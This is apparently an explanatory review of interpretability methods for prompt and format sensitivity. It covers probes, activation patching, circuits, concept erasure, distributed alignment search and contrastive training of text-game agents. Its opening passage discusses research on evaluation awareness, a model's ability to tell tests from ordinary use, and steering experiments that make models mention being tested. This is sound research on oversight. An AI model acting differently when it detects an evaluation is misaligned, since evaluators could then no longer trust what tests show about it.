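Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers have looked for it by training probes to separate benchmark questions from chat messages. But benchmark questions also differ in format, often having lettered options and a fixed layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) uses a crossed design, in which purpose and format vary independently, to separate the two.

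Devbunova took the last token's hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and fitted one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions against chat messages. Another probe trained on all four combinations of purpose and format. The last two columns show what percentage of prompts each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24:

| Purpose and format | Source | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four |
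|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Evaluation, free-form | MuTual, a dialogue dataset | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Chat, free-form | ShareGPT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chat, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe labelled nearly all the rewritten chat requests as evaluation and none of the free-form evaluation prompts, so it was detecting format. Length is an unlikely explanation, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and chat messages. Formal tone doesn't explain the result either, because when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the chat messages in academic language but left them free-form, the probe labelled almost none as evaluation. The results were similar at every reported layer from 8 to 31.

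In the usual probe's training data, format and purpose always went together, so the probe could have learned to detect either. Its failure shows that format was easier to learn, but the model may still encode purpose, and Devbunova doesn't claim otherwise.

The success of the other probe is harder to interpret because the four groups come from different datasets. The probe could reach the same scores by learning to label prompts from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual as evaluation, and prompts from ShareGPT or written by DeepSeek-V3 as non-evaluation. Its test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts, so the test would not reveal this. Devbunova describes the MuTual prompts, which are only the first turns of dialogues, as an approximation of an evaluation.

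Another of Devbunova's results fits this suspicion. AdvBench and HarmBench are benchmarks of harmful requests used to test whether models refuse, yet neither probe labelled any of their 920 prompts as evaluation. A probe that had learned to recognise evaluation in general might have labelled some of them correctly, so the result is easier to explain if the probes had learned to recognise their sources. This isn't conclusive, since a harmful request may contain no sign that it is a test. A stronger experiment would keep entire datasets out of training and test the probe on those.

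The tidying game avoids the problem because a program can write every game state in every formulation, so all groups come from the same source. A researcher could fit a probe on P0 to P2 to predict the best action, then test it on new kitchens in P3.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested whether a probe for evaluation awareness predicts what models write. They derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that introduced either a real user or an AI evaluator. In all six models, this direction distinguished chat messages from items in an honesty benchmark better than chance at the best layer, though the two sets also came from different sources. But it hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four models it was no better than for a random direction.

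Yet when Heidari and colleagues added the direction to the hidden states of four models, the models mentioned evaluation more. The average score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. At full strength, the added vector was as long as the average hidden state, and large additions made some models produce empty or garbled text. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes, but the experiment is weak evidence that it does so in ordinary use.

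### Activation patching in a household example

Ciaperoni and colleagues used activation patching to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, but the method can also compare two prompts in the same model. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and replaces its state at a chosen layer with the state from the same layer in a run on the other prompt. If the output changes, the difference between the two states affects the output.

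Take a simplified household game in which an agent is holding a mug and can "store" it, "wash" it or "open" the fridge, with one token for each action. In content A the mug is clean, so the agent should store it. In content B it is dirty, so the agent should wash it. The researcher runs content A with labels (P0), saves the state of the last prompt token at a middle layer, and puts it into a run on content B with tags (P2). Suppose that without the patch, the agent gets both right. The possible results are:

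| Action after the patch | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Store (right for A) | The state carries information that decides the action, and later layers can use it in a prompt with tags |
| Wash (right for B) | The state doesn't carry that information, other tokens outweigh it, or later layers can't read its code in a prompt with tags |
| Open (right for neither) | The patch disrupted the computation |

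If the agent still washes the mug, the researcher can narrow down the reason by patching in the state from content A with tags, so that only the content differs. If the agent now stores the mug, this position carries the deciding information, and the labelled state probably failed because it encodes that information differently. If the agent washes the mug again, the information is probably elsewhere at that layer.

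Changing only the wording of a prompt is most useful when the agent is overfitted. Suppose the agent washes the dirty mug when the prompt has labels but opens the fridge when it has tags. The researcher patches the agent's internal state from the labelled prompt into the run with tags. If the agent then washes the mug, the tags cause the failure through that state. The reverse patch, from tags to labels, shows whether the state is enough to cause the failure. If the agent gets both versions right without a patch, neither patch should change its action. A change would suggest that the agent encodes the two wordings in incompatible ways.

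For the overfitted agent, the patch that changes both wording and content helps separate their effects. If patching in the state from the prompt with labels and a clean mug makes the agent store the dirty mug, the patch has transferred the content. If the agent washes the mug, the patch has transferred the benefit of the familiar wording but not the content.

An action can stay the same even if the patch had a large effect, so researchers often measure the log odds *z* of one action over another. The share of the difference that a patch transfers is

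$$\frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{target}}}{z_{\text{source}} - z_{\text{target}}}$$

Let *z* be the log odds of storing over washing. Suppose *z* is +2 in the source run and −2 in the run that receives the patch. If the patch raises *z* to −0.5, it has closed 1.5 units of the 4-unit difference between the runs, or 38 percent, but the agent still washes the mug.

This share depends on which layer and position are patched. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that a patch always transfers exactly 100 percent if it replaces every position in a layer, or the last token's state after the final layer, so such a patch cannot show where the model keeps the information. A patch at a single position in an earlier layer is more informative, but the other positions still carry the original content. In one example, two film reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either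 word alone at layer 2 moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer about half as far as patching the whole layer.

Patching every position isn't possible between labels and tags because the prompts have different numbers of tokens. Real actions that are several tokens long are also a problem, since their later tokens can draw on unpatched parts of the prompt.

### Heads with causal effects and heads that carry concepts

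*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that, in the same models, patching and similarity picked out different attention heads, the units in each layer that move information between tokens. The study covered seven concepts, such as antonym, synonym and past tense, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. It used 50 prompts for each combination, 1,050 in all. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

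Each prompt taught its concept by example. A clean prompt might pair "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then ask for the partner of "clean". A corrupted one paired "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", so the relation was gone. Opiełka and colleagues put each head's average output from clean prompts into the corrupted runs and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They also ranked the heads by representational similarity analysis, which scored how well each head's outputs grouped the prompts by concept across formats. The two rankings had this many heads in common:

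| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The heads with the largest causal effect were therefore not the ones that best represented the concept across formats. But the lists overlap more than the first column suggests. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 100 would share about 10, while the two lists of 100 share 28. Two random sets of five would usually share none.

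Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the top causal heads to get a "function vector", and those of the top concept heads to get a "concept vector". In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors grouped by format, and those for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, though format still had some effect.

To see what each vector does, they added it to the hidden states in prompts that mixed two tasks, such as finding antonyms and translating into French. For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave "sweet" a probability of only 2 percent because it tended to translate. The table shows which token gained most after they added an antonym vector, with the gain in percentage points:

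| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open, French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vectors also reproduced the format of the prompts they were extracted from. This example favours the concept vectors because the researchers chose the steering strength and number of heads using antonym prompts. Across concepts and models, function vectors usually had larger effects when the extraction and test prompts had the same format, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. Concept vectors had very little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the task.

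Opiełka and colleagues also patched head outputs from one format into another. In Llama 3.1 70B, patching the most effective head's output from multiple-choice questions into open-ended English questions raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. In the other direction, the largest effect was 0.02. Most of the effective heads were again function-vector heads, and none were among the top five concept heads. A head's outputs can therefore differ greatly between formats and still have an effect across them, at least in some directions. This is another reason not to infer reliance on wording from a low similarity score.

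Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson had already found in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) that concept heads sometimes represent the right concept when the model gives a wrong answer. One would expect this if the answer depends mostly on other heads.

These studies concern models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, without changes to their weights. Fine-tuning on a single wording might strengthen heads that depend on the format, or it might connect concept heads more directly to the output. Patching the same heads before and after fine-tuning would show which of these happens.

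### Different circuits for different templates

A circuit is the set of components, and the connections between them, that produce an output. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt to see whether the circuit depends on the template. The prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", where the answer is "Mary". They varied in the order of the names and used 15 surface wordings.

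Their method starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards. For each attention head it reaches, it splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components, ranks them with integrated gradients, and removes the highest-ranked ones until the head no longer attends to the token in question. The removed contributions become connections in the circuit.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first, and surface wording had no clear effect. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that followed the surface wording. Models therefore differ in how sensitive they are to templates, even on the same simple task.

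Different circuits can still share components. In GPT-2, one attention head copies the right name to the output whichever order the names appear in, but how it finds that name depends on the order. Earlier heads mark the name as the second item in a pair if it comes second, while the copying head relies on more general cues about sentence structure if it comes first. One language model wrote these descriptions and another checked them, so Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. The method also doesn't trace the causes of the outputs of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

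Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the models answered correctly, so a template-specific circuit is not necessarily a fault. A fine-tuned agent could use different circuits for labels and tags and succeed with both. It would be overfitting to the prompt only if the circuit for the unfamiliar wording worked worse.

### Removing a property

Elazar and colleagues call their method of erasing a property from the hidden states amnesic probing. It uses iterative nullspace projection, which has three steps:

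1. Fit a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the probe's direction *w* from every hidden state:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

3. Fit a new probe to the changed states and repeat until no linear probe can read the property.

If *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 0), the new state is (0, 4). The old probe now gives the same answer for every state, but another direction may still encode the property, so one round is rarely enough. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) writes the whole procedure as a single projection, $I - (R_0 + \dots + R_n)$, where each $R_i$ projects onto the directions found in one round.

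Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, report that the repetition makes random changes to the states as well as removing the property, possibly because the later probes have little real signal left and fit chance patterns. A drop in performance could then come from these random changes rather than from the loss of the property. They recommend two more targeted methods. Mean projection removes only the directions that separate the average states of the classes, and LEACE makes the smallest change that stops every linear probe from reading the property.

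Removal can also take away more than the researcher intended if two properties are correlated. If most of the prompts with tags described dirty mugs, a probe for tags would partly detect dirt, and removing its direction would also remove some of the information about whether the mug is dirty. A crossed design prevents this by varying the two properties independently.

For the tidying agents, the researcher could remove the differences between the average states of P0 to P3, which span at most three directions. If an agent trained on P0 then did as well with tags as with labels, and no worse with labels than before, those differences were causing the gap. If it did badly with every formulation, the result would be unclear, because the agent might need those directions or the altered states might be unlike any that occurred in training.

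A gentler option is to move each P2 state by the difference between the two averages:

$$h' = h + \mu_{P_0} - \mu_{P_2}$$

This moves the states for tags to where the states for labels usually are and keeps the differences between kitchens. If the agent now succeeds with tags, the average shift caused the earlier failure. If it still fails, it may encode content differently under tags, which correcting the average shift can't fix.

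The model may still use the property even if its output doesn't change after a researcher tries to remove it. The property may remain in a form that linear probes can't detect, or later layers may recover it from tokens the researcher didn't edit.

### Patching only part of a state

A hidden state encodes wording, content and much else, so researchers would like to patch only the direction that carries one of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a direction by optimizing the patch to produce a chosen output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, object that the patch can produce that output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

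Their example is a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x$$

Only $h_3$ contributes to the output. $h_1$ varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and $h_2$ is connected but always zero. Suppose we patch from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1, only along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$ and by 0 in $h_2$, so the patch adds 2 to each. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although the patch did not change $h_3$, the unit that normally carries the input to the output.

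Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, in the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. They patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows how far the model's preference for the right name fell, where 100 percent means that it disappeared:

| What they patched at layer 8 | Fall in preference | Answers that flipped |
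|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the feed-forward layer, the learned direction had a large effect even though replacing the whole activation did not help. Removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output eliminated most of this effect. In the full hidden state, the learned direction kept most of its effect after the same removal, and Makelov and colleagues consider it genuine.

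In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They also point out that the feed-forward direction flipped at most 4.2 percent of answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that flips are too strict a measure, because several components contribute to the answer and one alone may not be enough to change it.

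Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for disconnected parts would reject $h_3$, the unit that determines the output in the tiny network. They calculate that removing the disconnected part of that direction lowers the output from 5 to 1.8. But the output falls only if the remaining vector is left shorter than length 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, as a patch along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, so the test can't tell good directions from bad ones in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in their example, since rotating the hidden units makes the misleading direction the faithful one.

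Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a simpler check that compares the effect of patching the learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state. If a state is split into parts at right angles, the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. So if one part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must have an effect of about −2. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the direction that DAS learned for film reviews just before the output had 3.0 times the effect of the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the whole state's effect instead of making the chosen answer as likely as possible. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the property.

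It is still uncertain how often patches use abnormal pathways in real models. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention produce hidden states unlike those in normal runs. These states can be harmless or activate hidden circuits. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by giving four models extra pathways that stayed inactive on all the test prompts. When DAS was trained on a task of choosing "he" or "she" with the more detectable kinds of pathway present, 81 to 100 percent of its successes depended mainly on those pathways.

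In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen detected almost no such successes (at most 0.8 percent). In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of successes on a grammar task looked suspicious, but only after they barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Their detector is unreliable when every unit stays within its normal range, so these figures could be too low.

A researcher who learns a "wording direction" for a tidying agent should therefore also patch the whole state. If patching the learned direction from P0 into P2 closes 90 percent of the gap in log odds, but patching the whole state at the same place closes 40 percent, then 40 percent is the better estimate of how much of the wording's effect passes through that state.

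## Training a model to treat different wordings alike

Patching changes a hidden state during one run, whereas training can change the hidden states that a model produces in every run. Aissi and colleagues used training to reduce prompt overfitting by adding a loss that makes hidden states more similar when the same content is worded differently. Their experiment also tests one explanation of the overfitting, that agents fail under a new wording because it produces unfamiliar hidden states. If so, making the states more alike should make success more even across wordings.

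### The contrastive loss

The loss compares three hidden states. Let $z_i^x$ be the state for content *x* in formulation $P_i$, and let *y* be some other content. Aissi and colleagues describe bringing $z_i^x$ and $z_j^x$ closer together, relative to the distance between $z_i^x$ and $z_i^y$. The standard way to write such a comparison is a triplet loss:

$$C^{(i,j)} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max\big(\lVert z_i^x - z_j^x \rVert^2 - \lVert z_i^x - z_i^y \rVert^2 + 1,\; 0\big)\Big]$$

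- The first squared distance is between two copies of the same content in different formulations. Reducing it lowers the loss.
- The other squared distance is between different contents in the same formulation. Increasing it lowers the loss.
- The 1 is a margin. The loss reaches zero only when the copies are closer than the different contents by at least 1, and the maximum stops it from going any lower.
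- The expectation is an average over contents from the games that the agent plays during training.

Suppose the squared distance between a kitchen with labels and the same kitchen with tags is 10, and the squared distance between two different kitchens with labels is 1. The loss is 10 − 1 + 1 = 10. If training changes these distances to 0.5 and 2, the expression inside the maximum is 0.5 − 2 + 1 = −0.5, so the loss is 0.

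The comparison with different contents is meant to stop the model from ignoring content. If the model gave every prompt the same hidden state, both distances would be zero and the loss would be 1. A loss of 1 is still much better than 10, so a falling loss doesn't guarantee that the hidden state preserves content.

The agent minimises this loss together with the usual reinforcement learning loss:

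$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \frac{\alpha}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} C^{(i,j)}$$

Here *n* is the number of formulations in the contrastive loss, which is four (P0 to P3), and α sets that loss's weight. Aissi and colleagues found that α = 0.5 gave the best balance. The sum has 16 terms, four of which pair a formulation with itself. The first distance is always zero in those four terms, so they only push different contents apart. The PPO loss uses only P0.

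### A token that can read the whole prompt

The loss applies to the state of a single token. In Flan-T5, that is the first token of the encoder's output.

GPT-Neo processes text from left to right, so its state for "Possible", the first word of every P0 prompt, is the same for every kitchen. Training that state to be closer to the states for the opening words of other formulations would teach the model nothing about kitchens.

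Aissi and colleagues solve this by adding a token at the start of the prompt and letting only that token attend to later ones. In the first layer, the new token can receive information about the mug on the dining table. In the next layer, "Possible" can receive this information from the new token because it comes after it in the prompt. The loss on one token can therefore influence the states of all the others.

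The new token also lets early tokens in GPT-Neo use information from later ones, which they couldn't do before. Some of the model's improvement may come from this rather than from the loss. Training a copy with the new token on all four formulations, with α set to zero, would separate the two effects.

### Success after contrastive training

In TWC-Medium, the contrastive agents won slightly more games under P0 to P3 than agents that received rewards under all four formulations. Mean success was 0.94 versus 0.88 for the 78M model and 0.89 versus 0.87 for the 780M model. Neither contrastive agent's success differed significantly across formulations.

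Only P4 tests an unfamiliar wording, because the contrastive loss used the other four:

| Model | Rewarded under P0 to P3 | Rewarded under P0, with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| Flan-T5 780M | 0.80 ± 0.06 | 0.86 ± 0.05 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.66 ± 0.02 | 0.76 ± 0.03 |

All three models did better with the contrastive loss. If the spreads are standard deviations over the five training runs, Welch's t-test (which compares two means without assuming equal spreads) gives p-values of about 0.04, 0.13 and less than 0.001, so the gain for the 780M model could easily be due to chance.

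P4 is also only partly new to the agents. It reuses the introduction from P3 and, like P1, puts the goal before the observation and the actions last. The main novelty is its labels, such as "What you see". Success under P4 therefore shows that the agents can cope with new labels in a partly familiar prompt. Showing more than that would require several held-out formulations, some with an unfamiliar structure.

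The results are weaker in BabyAI-Text:

- The 780M model averaged 0.82 with the contrastive loss, slightly below the 0.85 it reached with rewards under all four formulations.
- The 78M model averaged 0.52 against 0.49, but its success still differed between formulations (p = 0.003). With rewards under all four, the difference was not significant (p = 0.53).
- GPT-Neo did about equally well under P0 to P2 but worse under P3, the running prose. Its mean was still higher than with rewards under all four.

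Aissi and colleagues suggest that the amount of exploration in this game makes it hard to keep the meaning consistent across paraphrases. Another possibility is that small differences matter more here. "2 steps left" and "2 steps right" call for opposite moves, and a loss that pulls whole prompts together may not preserve that difference. Either way, the method helped least in the game that better tests whether an agent uses content.

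### Where the loss has to act

Pulling hidden states together doesn't help in every position. Aissi and colleagues also applied the loss to the average state of all tokens:

| Loss applied to | P0 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| First token | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The paper doesn't name the model, but the first-token scores average 0.94, which matches the 78M model in TWC-Medium. Mean success was 0.76 with the average of all tokens, no better than the 0.80 this model reached after training on P0 without contrastive loss.

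There are no similarity scores for this version, so the loss may have failed to align the averaged states. If it did align them, the hidden states would have changed without the expected change in behaviour. The averages could also match while the states for the few goal words remained far apart.

Among the first five layers of GPT-Neo, success was also higher when the loss acted on an earlier layer. Aissi and colleagues explain that this leaves the later layers free to learn the task.

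### What happened to the hidden states

Contrastive training raised the similarity between copies of the same content in all three models. The table compares the untrained models with the contrastive ones. The last two columns split the squared length of a hidden state into a shared part, a formulation part and a content part, as in the earlier illustration.

| Model | Inter similarity | Intra similarity | Formulation share | Content share |
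|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M | 0.376 → 0.806 | 0.992 → 0.907 | 62% → 19% | 0.8% → 9.3% |
| Flan-T5 780M | 0.469 → 0.812 | 0.998 → 0.939 | 53% → 19% | 0.2% → 6.1% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.552 → 0.94 | 0.995 → 0.994 | 45% → 6% | 0.5% → 0.6% |

The loss directly rewards inter similarity, so the increase shows that the optimisation worked but is not independent evidence that the agents now rely on content. The same applies to the new UMAP plot for GPT-Neo, in which the four formulations overlap, because the plot largely shows the same similarities.

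The intra scores are more informative. Different contents became easier to tell apart in the Flan-T5 models but stayed almost as similar as before in GPT-Neo. In GPT-Neo, then, the training seems to have removed differences between wordings without making the content more prominent. GPT-Neo still improved on P4, perhaps because a small content part was enough once the wording varied less.

Even after this training, the formulation share is larger than the content share in all three models. Copies of one kitchen in different formulations are therefore still further apart, on average, than different kitchens in the same formulation, the opposite of what the loss was designed to produce. Either the loss was still far from zero when training ended, or the similarity scores come from a different token or layer than the one used in the loss.

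The scores for individual formulations in the 78M model are also odd. Under P2, different contents had a similarity of 0.999 both before and after contrastive training, yet the model still won 95 percent of its games under P2, if the table of success rates by formulation describes this model. Flan-T5's decoder can read the encoder's output for every token, so the agent may have found the content elsewhere in the prompt.

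### Whether behaviour follows

The best evidence that alignment changes behaviour is the contrastive agents' success under prompt formulations P1 to P3. These agents received no rewards under those formulations, yet the 78M model won more than 90 percent of its games in each. The contrastive loss must have carried over what the agent learned under P0.

An agent trained this way might improve because it learns to align prompts with the same content, or only because it sees the other formulations. To find out which, a researcher could train a control agent with the same loss but shuffle the contents, so that a kitchen described with labels is paired with a different kitchen described with tags. The control agent would process the same prompts without learning which ones match. If it did as well as the agent trained on matching pairs, aligning content would not explain the improvement.

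The agents trained with rewards under all four formulations succeeded about equally often under each, even without similar hidden states. Greater similarity also does not always come with greater success. After contrastive training, GPT-Neo had the highest inter similarity of the models but the lowest success under P4. This comparison is between different models, so a better test would vary α within one model and measure both similarity and success on new formulations.

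The 78M model's saliency maps also became more even across formulations. This evidence is somewhat more independent than the similarity scores, because the loss contains no saliency term. But the gradients used to compute the maps pass through the hidden states that the loss made more similar, and uneven maps had already predicted poorly which agents fail.

Aissi and colleagues also tested knowledge that neither loss trains directly. One test asks which object suits a household task, for example choosing laundry detergent over crackers for washing clothes. The other describes a series of actions and asks how many objects are in a given place. These are the accuracies:

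| Training | Choosing an object | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.487 | 0.088 |
| Rewards under P0 | 0.490 | 0.134 |
| Rewards under P0 to P3 | 0.502 | 0.253 |
| Rewards under P0, with contrastive loss | 0.632 | 0.516 |

The contrastive agent did significantly better than the others on both tests. Aissi and colleagues conclude that it understands the environment better. However, the questions are also prompts with unfamiliar wording, so the agent may already have had this knowledge and only become better at responding to new prompts.

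The counting result is particularly hard to explain as knowledge of the game, since tidying a room doesn't require counting. An agent could also score well by giving one common answer, such as "2", every time. Comparing its accuracy with the accuracy of always giving the most frequent answer would test for this.

### What training examples have in common

The contrastive loss acts on hidden states. Researchers can also study what fine-tuning teaches by looking at how each training example would change the model's weights. If two examples have similar gradients, a training step on one also tends to reduce the loss on the other.

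In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) used a crossed design to test whether such gradients reflect the task or the answer format. They took questions from five benchmarks, including trivia, school mathematics and predicting the output of code, and wrote each set in seven answer formats. The formats fall into three classes: two-way judgements such as True/False, a choice of four options, and JSON, a structured data format. They used 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets.

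For every example, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer tokens. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of examples from two datasets. Individual gradients are noisy, which lowers this average, so they divided it by a correction based on how similar the gradients are within each dataset:

$$\tilde{c}(A,B) = \frac{\hat{c}(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\, c_B}}$$

For example, if the average similarity is 0.08 between two datasets and 0.2 within each of them, the corrected value is 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4.

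Corrected similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks with the same class of answer format, and about 0 between versions of the same benchmark with different classes of format. Pairs that shared neither benchmark nor format class averaged −0.001, so sharing a task made almost no difference. The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and at checkpoints from early pretraining onwards.

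The updates may still contain task content. The correction treats everything that differs between examples in a dataset as noise, which in a trivia dataset includes the fact each question is about. An update could teach the model that fact without pointing in the same direction as updates from other trivia questions. Kim and colleagues therefore show that answer format dominates what the updates share, but they don't show that fine-tuning teaches only format.

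The result matters in practice for methods that choose training data by gradient similarity, such as LESS, which selects the 5 percent of a pool whose gradients best match a target benchmark. For MMLU, which has lettered answers, LESS raised the share of examples with lettered answers 3.7-fold, but only from about 0.9 percent of the pool to about 3 percent of the selection. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that examples in the target's format often improve benchmark scores.

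Answer format is different from prompt wording. The tidying agents choose from the same action names under P0 to P3, so answer format can't explain why they do worse with tags than with labels. Format and wording can overlap, since a multiple-choice prompt has to list its options, but Kim and colleagues did not vary a prompt's wording while keeping its answer the same.

A researcher could adapt their design to the tidying agents by testing whether PPO gradients are more similar for the same kitchen described with labels and with tags, or for different kitchens all described with labels. If gradients were similar when the wording matched but not when the best action matched, this would help explain why what the agents learn from rewards under one wording carries over imperfectly to others.

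### Varied and noisy instructions

A simpler remedy is to vary the wording during training without intervening directly on the hidden states. Training on rewards under four formulations, P0 to P3, is one example. For models that learn from examples, Alajrami and colleagues note that recent instruction datasets already contain many paraphrases written by language models, usually as clean text.

Their own experiment, on damaged instructions, used about 123,000 training examples and varied the share with damage from none to all. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they then tested the models with every instruction damaged:

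| Model | No fine-tuning | All training instructions intact | Half damaged | All damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 54.9 | 50.6 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 56.8 |

Fine-tuning on intact instructions made Qwen worse at handling damaged ones, and damaging half of the training instructions prevented almost all of this loss. In Llama, fine-tuning helped slightly whether or not the instructions were damaged. Damaging training instructions can therefore keep a model from becoming more sensitive to damage, but it made little difference when fine-tuning had not caused that problem.

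Results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are harder to interpret. After training on intact instructions, Qwen scored 80.6 with intact test instructions, 12.6 when a quarter of them were damaged and 44.6 when all of them were. The score rose again when more instructions were damaged, which sensitivity to noise alone can't explain.

Unlike alignment, adding noise to instructions does not require a second formulation, but it can change the task. If the noise deletes "dirty" from "dirty mug", the right action may change from washing the mug to storing it. A contrastive loss that treated the damaged and intact prompts as equivalent would train the agent to ignore whether the mug is dirty. The four formulations of the tidying game carry some of this risk too, because the loss pulls P3, which hints at putting things away, towards P0, which has no such hint.

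Researchers have also aligned hidden states in models that learn from examples. Alajrami and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Yan and colleagues that pulls together instructions that differ only in wording and pushes apart those that differ in meaning. They also cite a 2025 comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, which found that on classification tasks with damaged words and characters, having the model repeatedly clean up its own input worked better than aligning representations.

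Another approach adapts the agent after training. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* distinguishes two reasons why agents fail in new environments. They may misunderstand the form of their observations, such as an unfamiliar format, or how their actions change the environment. The paper proposes a separate method for each, using information the agent gathers during use. An agent that adapts could do well under a new wording even if its original training had made it rely heavily on the old one, so a researcher would have to switch the adaptation off to test what the agent learned in training.
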